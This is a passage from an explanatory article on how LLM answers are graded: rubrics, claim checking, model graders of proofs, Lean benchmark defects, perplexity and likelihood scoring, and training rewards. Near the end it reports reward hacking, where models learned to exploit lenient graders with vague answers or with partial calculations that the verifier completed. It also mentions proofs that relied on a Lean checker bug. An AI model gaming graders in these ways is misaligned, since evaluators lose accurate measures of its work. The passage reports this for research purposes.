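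On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the two versions. Farrow and colleagues summarize the results by adding the share of pairs in which the original scored higher to half the share of ties. A rubric that always detects the error gets 1, and one that never does gets 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, about what it would get if the original won 30% of the pairs, tied 60% and lost 10%. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

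Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians strongly agreed that these errors could change a patient's care. A physician who writes a criterion for the right drug can't also list every wrong dose. Criteria that named a specific medical fact helped most. In a separate test with highly specific rubrics, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 3.6% to 39%. Specific criteria also narrowed the gap between weak and strong graders, so the conversation-specific criteria missing from HealthBench's validation data may be easier to grade than the general ones.

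The inserted errors may not be typical of the errors models make on their own, and physicians may have written criteria for the most common of those natural errors. But the experiment shows that an answer can get a high rubric score and still contain a dangerous mistake.

A rubric can also give credit for mentioning a point without getting it right. If a criterion for the ice question read "Discusses the temperature of the deepest water", the false sentence would earn points. The criterion "States that the deepest water stays at about 4 °C" would prevent this. Graders can also fill in what a response lacks. Deng and colleagues' grader rejected more than 90% of the empty or manipulative answers they tested it on. But in some of the remaining cases, the student's answer was just the word "solution", and the grader reconstructed a correct explanation from the reference and gave credit for it.

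Rubrics can be too strict as well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists, among common faults, missing criteria and requirements that were not in the question. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) finds both faults in rubrics for code, as well as cases where the grader erred despite a sound rubric. One task was to set a new default value for file permissions. Twelve of the fourteen submitted solutions made the same effective change as the reference, but the grader gave them different verdicts.

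### Checking a response claim by claim

Claim checking starts from the response instead of a list of expected points, so it can catch errors that nobody anticipated. The response about ice makes five claims:

- Water expands when it freezes.
- Ice is less dense than liquid water.
- Ice insulates the water below it.
- The deepest water stays at 0 °C.
- Water is densest at 0 °C.

The first three claims are true. Precision is the share of the response's claims that are right, so it is 3/5 = 60%. Suppose the reference makes the same three true claims and adds that the deepest water stays at about 4 °C. The response covers three of these four, so its recall is 75%. A response that said only "Ice is less dense than liquid water" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

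Precision alone therefore rewards saying little, and it also rewards padding. Adding five obvious truths, such as "Ice is cold", would raise the long response's precision from 60% to 80% without correcting any errors. Measuring recall requires a list of what the response should have covered, which a rubric's positive criteria supply. The two methods complement each other, since a rubric mostly measures recall and claim checking mostly measures precision.

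Farrow and colleagues tried claim checking on 380 pairs for which the rubric had given both versions the same score. Their program split each response into claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and flagged the unsupported ones. It extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may be right, but with so many of them the program is hard to use without human review.

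Many evaluations of research reports written by AI agents check only whether the cited source supports each claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out that this skips claims without a citation and accepts claims whose source is outdated or disputed. They instead label each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradicted by the wider literature, and a sentence gets the label of its worst part.

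Huang and colleagues tested how reliably experts check claims by asking PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists misjudged between 24% and about half of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they also got wrong.

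The experts did much better when they reviewed disagreements between an AI agent and the existing labels. The agent checked the claims and had to submit evidence wherever it disagreed with a label. An expert then decided whether the label or the agent's answer was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. This suggests that the experts' main difficulty was finding the relevant evidence. Low agreement between a claim checker and unassisted experts may therefore be due to the experts' mistakes.

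DeepFact's own checking agent was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, an older claim checker, on the resulting benchmark. The comparison may favour the agent somewhat, because agents of this kind proposed many of the corrections to the benchmark's labels.

### Correct answers with invalid proofs

In mathematics, a checker can compare a response's final answer with the reference, and an expert can grade the argument that leads to it.

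In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants judge whether responses with correct final answers also contained valid proofs. The problems came from MathArena, a collection of recent competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. They also report that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, but don't make clear whether this is a share of all its answers or of the correct ones. Either way, roughly 30% to 40% of o3's correct answers had an invalid proof.

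Older models did worse. In *CHAMP* (2024), Google's PaLM 2 Medium got 14.7% of the final answers right but produced only one fully correct solution in 136 attempts. Yes/no questions were especially easy to get right with faulty reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) made the same comparison on olympiad problems and concluded that scores based on final answers "grossly overestimate" models' reasoning abilities.

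The size of the overestimate varies between models, so it can change their ranking. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which has one set of olympiad-level problems with short answers and two sets that require proofs. Human experts graded the proofs.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
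| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The columns use different problems, so the drop from one to the next doesn't measure how many answers had invalid proofs. The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost tied on short answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points on the basic proofs. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by 7.5 points on short answers but trailed it by 12.3 points on the basic proofs.

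### How well models grade proofs

Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators would like language models to grade proofs too, but this is much harder than matching short answers. Luong and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders on 98.9% of responses when matching short answers. It chose the right category for only 44.3% of proofs when it had to sort them into correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model on this task, o3, reached 54.0%, while guessing would give about 25%.

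Luong and colleagues also report a much better result for average scores. With a reference solution and grading guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average scores for 14 models correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Part of the improvement comes from the extra information and part from averaging over 30 problems, which cancels out many errors on single proofs. The correlation fell to 0.87 across 170 internal Google systems. Such a grader can rank models whose scores differ widely, but its grade for a single proof isn't dependable. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) recommends treating a gap between this grader's scores and those of human experts as a possible sign that a system has learned to exploit the grader.

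*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the leniency of model graders. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts graded them. Seven models, one of which had also written proofs, then graded the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had refined. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V3 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%.

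DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, but largely because its errors offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and it failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Applying the formula for measured scores gives

0.877 · 67.7% + 0.396 · 32.3% = 72.2%.

With these error rates, a true 20-point difference between two models would be measured as about 10 points. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

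The graders were too generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average, but in complex analysis DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept proofs that leave out standard steps, while the models deduct points for the omission. A rubric that explicitly penalized unexplained use of advanced theorems made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 with the ordinary rubric and 0.67 with the stricter one.

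Dekoninck and colleagues are more optimistic about model graders. On 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate and false acceptances in QEDBench imply that it agreed with the experts about 82% of the time overall. Dekoninck and colleagues mostly used high-school competition problems, and 64% of the proofs in their test were wrong, so a grader could reach 64% by rejecting everything, slightly better than GPT-4.1 did.

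They also found that o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Giving the graders an official solution changed most graders' accuracy by less than 4 points, while Yan and colleagues had found gains of 8 to 18 points from a reference for short answers. A grader can tell whether a short answer is right by comparing it with the reference, but a reference proof may take a different route from the proof being graded and so be little help in finding its errors.

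A detailed marking scheme seems to help more. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), collected 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems and had experts score them from 0 to 7. One of their marking schemes, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, awards 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 for each of three other steps. It limits the total to 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed, and gives nothing for "merely stating theorems". These rules address the weakness of rubrics that give credit for mentioning an idea.

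Every model that Ma and colleagues tested graded better with a marking scheme. Their best grader, ProofGrader, gave o3 the scheme and a reference solution and combined several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low, so it was not lenient overall. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions with large errors and found that ProofGrader sometimes treated a false claim on which the whole proof depended as a small omission. It also gave credit to proofs whose structure resembled the marking scheme even when the argument failed.

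Model graders can be similarly lenient with students' work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a solution that received 2 of 14 points from experts and 11 from a Gemini model. The experts judged that an early mistake invalidated everything after it, while Gemini deducted only a few points for it. Selected cases like this don't show how often model graders are too lenient.

A program can do part of the grading when a proof has to construct something. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 combinatorics problems that require a proof, and half of them also require an explicit example, such as a colouring or a tiling. A program checks the example, and a language model grades the proof. If the example fails, a high proof score drops. Zhang and colleagues introduced this rule because highly rated proofs with failed examples often asserted that an object exists without showing how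 to build it.

### Proofs in Lean and the statements they prove

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its *kernel*, a small core program, accepts a proof only if it establishes the stated theorem. The kernel needs no reference proof, so it can reliably check a proof that runs to thousands of lines and takes an unexpected route.

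The kernel checks the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem they meant. For example, n − 1 < n is true for every integer n. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so for n = 0 the statement becomes 0 < 0, which is false. If the author declares n as a natural number instead of an integer, no model can prove the statement.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, Lean could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or assumptions that contradict each other. These counts are not error rates, because many problems appear in several versions and many warnings are harmless. About half of the certified defects seem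 to come from ProverBench, where 199 warnings concern statements that Lean accepts without proof, so a model could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

Other defects take a mathematician to spot. The Lean version of one ProofNet problem omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which the theorem needs. One ProverBench problem was already wrong in English. It describes the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but the left side is then 28 and the right side 40. The correct formula swaps x and u, which gives x = 1 and y = 4 for n = 1, and both sides equal 16.

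Defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other translations are too easy because they leave out part of the problem. When the audit compared ProofNet with a version in which people had repaired such statements, the models' pass rates were lower on the repaired version. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can have a plausible total score and still give credit for the wrong problems.

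The checking software can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a complete proof. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version, listing the assumptions behind every accepted proof, and banning commands that bypass Lean's kernel.

Such precautions help ensure that the proof is valid, but not that the English problem was translated correctly into Lean. Checking the translation again requires judging whether two wordings mean the same thing, and language models are only moderately useful for this. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the translation errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. It can help narrow down which statements to inspect first, but a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean still has to read them.

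## Scoring the probability of the reference answer

Every method so far grades text that the tested model wrote, and grading long answers this way requires a rubric, a claim checker or an expert. Likelihood scoring avoids this work by giving the model the question followed by the reference answer and recording the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference. The procedure is the same for a whole number and a page of proof, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the model answers correctly.

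### From token probabilities to perplexity

The probability of the reference is the product of its token probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. An example is the reference "Ice is less dense than liquid water", with one token per word and invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| is | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| less | 0.3 | −1.20 |
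| dense | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| than | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| liquid | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| water | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Whole reference | 0.0175 | −4.05 |

Long references have lower probabilities than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. To compare references of different lengths, evaluators divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, and many then convert the result to perplexity:

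average log-probability = log P(reference | question) / number of tokens

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability).

Here the average is −4.05/7 = −0.58 and the perplexity is 1.78, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.78 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean it predicted every token with certainty.

Replacing "less" with "more" makes the sentence false. If the model gives "more" a probability of 0.1 and the other six probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 2.09, so the model correctly assigns the false sentence a lower probability. The change lowers the total log-probability by log 0.3 − log 0.1 = 1.10. In a 200-token answer, the same change would lower the average log-probability per token by only 1.10/200, or about 0.005, and raise the perplexity by about half a percent.

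A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator combines log-probabilities across questions. Suppose one question's reference has 2 tokens and a log-probability of −4, and another's has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −20. Dividing the sum by all 102 tokens gives −0.24. Averaging each reference separately gives −2 and −0.2, and the mean of those is −1.1. The pooled average mostly reflects long references, while the mean of separate averages gives every question equal weight. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions.

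### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their per-token averages hard to compare. Suppose another model splits "liquid" into "liq", with a probability of 0.5, and "uid", with a probability of 1. It gives the whole sentence the same probability as the first model did, but the average now covers eight tokens instead of seven. The perplexity therefore falls from 1.78 to 1.66, which makes the second model look better even though both predicted the text equally well.

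*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces the remedy to a principle from 2019: perplexities per token are not comparable across tokenizers, but a measure is comparable if its denominator depends only on the text. *Bits per byte* divides by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text:

bits per byte = −log P(reference | question) / (ln 2 · number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. The sentence about ice is 35 bytes long, one per letter or space, so both models score 4.05/(0.693 · 35) = 0.167 bits per byte. Perplexity per word also allows a fair comparison, because the sentence has seven words whichever tokenizer is used. If all the models are scored on the same references, their total log-probabilities can be compared without dividing by length.

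Bits per byte also has limits. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, the benchmark *Paloma* (2023) treats it as only a partial correction and recommends giving all models the same vocabulary where possible, which is only possible for researchers who train the models themselves. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that the same content can take up different numbers of bytes in different scripts. A Greek letter takes two bytes and an English letter one, so comparing a model's bits per byte in Greek and in English doesn't show which language it predicts better. Perplexity can be even more misleading here. If a tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar script into many small pieces, dividing by more tokens lowers the perplexity even when the model has learned nothing of the language.

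### Models that reason before answering

A reference answer contains no chain of thought, but many models need one to reach the answer. An evaluator can let the model write its reasoning, then append the reference and compute the reference's probability. The result depends on which chain the model happened to write. If the reference is 12 and the chain ends with the answer 14, the probability of 12 will be close to zero, even if most other chains would have led to 12.

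The probability that the model gives the reference answer is therefore an average over all the chains it could write:

P(reference | question) = average over chains z of P(reference | question, z).

There are too many possible chains to include them all, so evaluators sample N of them, average the probabilities and take the logarithm of that average. Averaging the logarithms instead gives too low a result. Suppose half the chains give the reference a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.001. The average probability is 0.45, and its logarithm is −0.80. The average of the logarithms is −3.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03.

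An evaluator who samples one chain per question makes this mistake without noticing, because averaging the scores over the benchmark then means averaging logarithms. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the effect on versions of a small Llama model that they had trained on MATH in different ways. For one version, the average log-probability was −1.97 with one chain per question and −1.32 with 32. For another, it rose only from −0.79 to −0.68. The error therefore differs between models and doesn't cancel out when comparing them.

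This underestimate can even change a ranking. A third version scored −1.08 with one chain and −0.77 with 32. A model trained to answer without reasoning scored −0.97, so the third version ranked below it with one chain and above it with 32. The model without reasoning has no chains to average over, so its score doesn't have this error. Even 32 chains give a slight underestimate on average.

The gap almost disappeared on long mathematical proofs. A Llama version that wrote about 470 tokens of reasoning scored −1.286 with one chain and −1.285 with 32. Dividing by proof length shrinks any difference, but the result also suggests that the reasoning had little effect on how well the model predicted the reference's wording.

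### Several wordings of one answer

A model that can correctly explain why ice floats may usually give response A's explanation, that water expands when it freezes. It then assigns most of its probability to sentences about expansion and little to the reference answer, which is about density. Suppose it assigns 70% to correct answers in total but only 2% to the reference wording, which gives a log-probability of −3.9. A weaker model that assigns 15% to correct answers, including 10% to the reference wording, scores −2.3 and ranks higher.

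*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions, where many evaluators took the most probable option as the model's answer. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may give much more probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. The wrong option "Puddle" can then score higher than "Whirlpool bath" because it is a more common word. Similarly, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

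Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing out how common each option is:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:").

If the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" a hundredfold and that of "Puddle" fourfold, "Whirlpool bath" scores higher on this ratio even if it remains less probable than "Puddle". The table compares the ratio with the plain probability and the average log-probability per token for the largest GPT-3 model.

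| Benchmark | Plain probability | Average per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The ratio was the best method on most of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tested, but each of the three methods is best on at least one dataset in this table. On HellaSwag the options are whole continuations, so plain probability likely favours the short ones. Changing only the formula moves the same model's score by about 25 points on OpenBookQA and 24 on HellaSwag, so a likelihood-based accuracy means little unless the evaluator reports the formula.

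Later work found that competing wordings explain less than this suggests. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when they could change a model's choice at all. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, other wordings can't change the choice if

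1 − (total probability of the options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the runner-up).

Listing the options in the prompt, along with a few solved examples, moves most of the probability onto those options. For models trained to follow instructions, with two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the questions on any of three benchmarks. But two models trained only to predict text, OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie, did substantially worse when the options were listed. Holtzman and colleagues' ratio still helped when the prompt left the options out, but it generally lowered the accuracy of models that benefited from having them listed.

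This remedy doesn't work for scoring a single reference, because listing the reference in the prompt would reveal the answer. The ideal score would add up the probabilities of all correct wordings, but that requires knowing every member of A_Q. An evaluator can estimate the sum by sampling many responses and counting how many mean the same as the reference. This count requires an answer matcher, so the estimate amounts to answer matching over repeated runs.

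In Chandak and colleagues' comparison of grading methods, choosing the most probable option agreed poorly with the true grades. On the hardest MATH problems, its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether Qwen2.5-7B could solve the problem, with a Scott's π of 0.07, compared with 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the missing chain of thought may be the reason, since the model had to rate the options without working anything out. That is plausible for competition mathematics, where few answers are obvious, so the result is weaker evidence against likelihood scoring on simple recall questions or with sampled chains of thought.

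### Decisive tokens and incidental ones

In the ice example, the largest penalty comes from "Ice" rather than "less". The model may encode the correct physics and still put more probability on an answer that begins with "Because", "It" or "Water". A model that gave "Ice" a probability of 0.6 and "less" only 0.1 would get the same perplexity of 1.78, because 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.2 · 0.3. That second model might give "more" a probability of 0.8, which would mean it favours the wrong answer. Perplexity therefore can't show whether a model's score comes from predicting the reference answer's style or its factual content.

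Formatting has the same effect. A chat model that usually opens with a heading or repeats the question will give a low probability to the first word of a plain reference, whether or not it can answer the question about ice correctly. *Paloma* warns that strings that occur often can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte and hide differences on rarer ones. Switching from tokens to bytes doesn't help here because it changes only the denominator.

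The problem grows with the length of the text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA 2, which can process only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a similar perplexity to models built for long texts, although it could not handle those texts. A model can predict most tokens in a long document well from the few sentences before them, without using anything from earlier chapters.

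In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that perplexity hides how well a model predicts the few tokens that require the long context, because it averages over all tokens. Their alternative, LongPPL, finds these key tokens by comparing the model's predictions with a long and a short context, and concentrates the score on them.

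LongPPL's weighting of tokens does not suit every kind of text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared LongPPL with ordinary perplexity on different styles of chain of thought, using Gemma-3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how well the styles worked, while two settings of LongPPL reached 0.60 and 0.62. The chains were short, so LongPPL had little distant context to pick out.

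Even when a single word decides whether a sentence is right, other tokens also contribute to the difference in perplexity between the right and wrong versions. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each token contributed to this difference in four open-weight models. It used pairs of prompts that differed in one or a few decisive words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself".

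On two grammar tasks, the decisive words explained at most half of the difference in perplexity between the correct and incorrect prompts. On a test of ambiguous sentences, they explained more, and sometimes all of it. In sentences about stereotypes, the final full stop also contributed. Models could reach high accuracy by giving the correct prompt the lower perplexity, even when much of the difference came from other words. Across tasks, accuracy was not correlated with the share of the difference that the decisive words explained.

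Prins and colleagues conclude that the models partly rely on cues other than the expected ones. Some of the result may also have arisen because changing a word legitimately changes what should follow it. For example, a full stop can become less probable because the sentence now seems to need an explanation. The ice example kept the other six probabilities fixed for simplicity, but in a real model "more" would also change the probabilities of "dense", "liquid" and "water". A difference in perplexity between two answers therefore doesn't show that the model detected the error in one of them.

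### Confidence and accuracy

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models even when the answer is a single token. They consider a model that answers questions with two possible answers. It is right on a share a of them and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. The correct answer has a probability of c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, so

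log-perplexity = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c).

Setting this expression equal for two models gives the accuracy a more confident model needs to tie with a less confident one. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models.

| Pair | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | 70% | 0.60 | 1.88 |
| 1 | Confident | 78% | 0.95 | 2.01 |
| 2 | Cautious | 90% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
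| 2 | Confident | 77% | 0.80 | 1.72 |

In pair 1, the confident model is right more often but has the worse perplexity, because it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.05 whenever it is wrong. It would need an accuracy of about 80.3% to match the other model's perplexity. In pair 2, the confident model is 13 percentage points less accurate but has the better perplexity. If a model's confidence reaches 1, a single error makes its perplexity infinite.

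There is a good case for using perplexity to measure how far to trust a model's probabilities, but not as a substitute for accuracy. For a given accuracy, the formula gives the lowest perplexity when confidence equals accuracy. In each pair, the model with the worse perplexity is the one whose confidence is further from its accuracy. If confidence always equalled accuracy, the more accurate model would always have the lower perplexity.

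Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about long answers. The task is to copy a string of zeros and ones, and the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, with position embeddings (the numbers that mark where each token stands) of a "compact" kind that covers most of those in common use.
- It always writes the most probable bit, and its probabilities never fall below some fixed positive number.
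- There is an infinite string whose every beginning the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least c, where c is above one half.

Then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though that string's log-perplexity is at most slightly above −log c. If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of these wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

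The proof starts from an earlier result that such a Transformer gives nearly the same output for two long inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens. Flipping one bit of a very long string that the model copies correctly barely changes the input, so the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error adds a limited amount to the total log loss, and dividing by the length makes it negligible. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives each of the 999 unchanged bits a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit 0.001. The copy is wrong, but the perplexity of the correct string is 1.008.

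Experiments with a small Transformer and with Gemma 3 4B showed the predicted trend, though Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early. The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not that they are common. It also depends mostly on the averaging. In the 1,000-bit example, the total log-probability is −7.9, while a correct copy with probability 0.999 on every bit would score −1.0, so the error is easy to see without averaging.

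Veličković and colleagues tested how often selecting a model by perplexity gives the wrong one. They trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saved a version every 100 training steps, and compared each version's perplexity with its F1 score. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities and was one of the most confident. This is a toy task that is known to be hard for Transformers, but the result suggests that perplexity is least reliable on questions unlike the training data, which many benchmarks are meant to contain.

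### What the score does measure

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results on DeepScaleR, a set of short-answer mathematics problems, show how likelihood and accuracy differ in trained models. All four versions in the table started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For the three that reason, the log-probabilities come from 32 reasoning chains per question.

| What the training rewarded or taught | Correct, greedy decoding | Correct, random sampling | Average log-probability |
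|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the correct answer | 28.6% | 28.5% | −2.01 |
| Probability of the reference | 31.8% | 28.5% | −1.63 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 32.4% | 18.0% | −0.79 |
| Writing the reference without reasoning | 9.9% | 5.1% | −1.01 |

The version that doesn't reason is right about a third as often as the version rewarded for correct answers, but its average log-probability for the reference answer is much higher. Sampling more chains might narrow this gap, since 32 chains still underestimate the rewarded version's log-probability.

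The version trained on log-probability gets a good likelihood score even though it also gives considerable probability to answers other than the reference. As a result, it does best with greedy decoding, and its accuracy falls from 32.4% to 18.0% with random sampling. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that such a model spreads its probability over all plausible answers, so it is not confident when it is wrong. The version rewarded for correct answers does equally well under both kinds of decoding, which suggests that it puts nearly all its probability on one answer after each chain.

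Because it uses a logarithm, likelihood scoring penalizes a model heavily for giving the correct answer almost no probability, while accuracy gives a hesitant error and a confident one the same score. If a model lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.000001, its expected accuracy on that question drops by less than one percentage point, but the answer's log-probability falls from −4.6 to −13.8.

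Likelihood also reflects partial knowledge. Suppose a model's most probable answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.4, while the probability of the correct answer rises during training from 0.001 to 0.3. With greedy decoding the model still gives the wrong answer, so exact match stays at zero, but the log-probability of the correct answer improves from −6.9 to −1.2. This makes the score useful for tracking the progress of a model that can't yet solve a task, and it is one reason some researchers use it as a training reward.

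A single average still can't show where a model is strong or weak. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed language models with several methods and compared their perplexity on Wikipedia text with their performance on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the methods correctly for classifying texts but not for answering questions about numbers. For example, GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse throughout the numerical questions. Wanda preserved much more of the models' ability to classify texts than of their ability to work with numbers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity on large collections of text as a measure of AI progress, and the same caution applies there.

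All of these scores require the model's probabilities for the reference's tokens. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens the model generated is not enough, because the reference may contain tokens that the model would never generate. Evaluators without this access can sample responses and count the correct ones, but they lose most of the information about rare answers. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand and another with a probability of one in a million will both usually be missing from 100 samples, even though their log-probabilities differ by 6.9.

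## What happens when the scores become training rewards

Developers also use these scores to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several responses to each question, and a grader gives each response a numerical *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If exact match accepts one of four responses, the average reward is 0.25, so the accepted response is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. If it accepts all four or none, the model learns nothing from that question. Two algorithms common in this research are GRPO, which divides the differences from the average by their standard deviation, and RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the other responses' rewards.

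A flaw in a grader affects a benchmark score only when the tested model writes a response that triggers it. Training makes such responses more common, because each undeserved reward raises the probability of similar responses. After thousands of updates, the model may write almost nothing but these responses. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *NOVER* that a model can learn to exploit a language model grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects. When the grader had lenient instructions, the model learned to give rough ideas instead of precise answers, and its accuracy under stricter grading fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. With strict instructions, the grader gave too few rewards during training, and the model reached only 21.6%. With a verifier trained specially for WebInstruct, it reached 30.0%, compared with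 29.2% for the untrained model when told to reason step by step. The model trained with this verifier sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation and prompted the verifier to finish it, and the verifier then gave credit for the result.

### Likelihood as a reward

Likelihood rewards need no separate grader. The model writes a chain of thought, and the training program computes the probability of each reference token after that chain.

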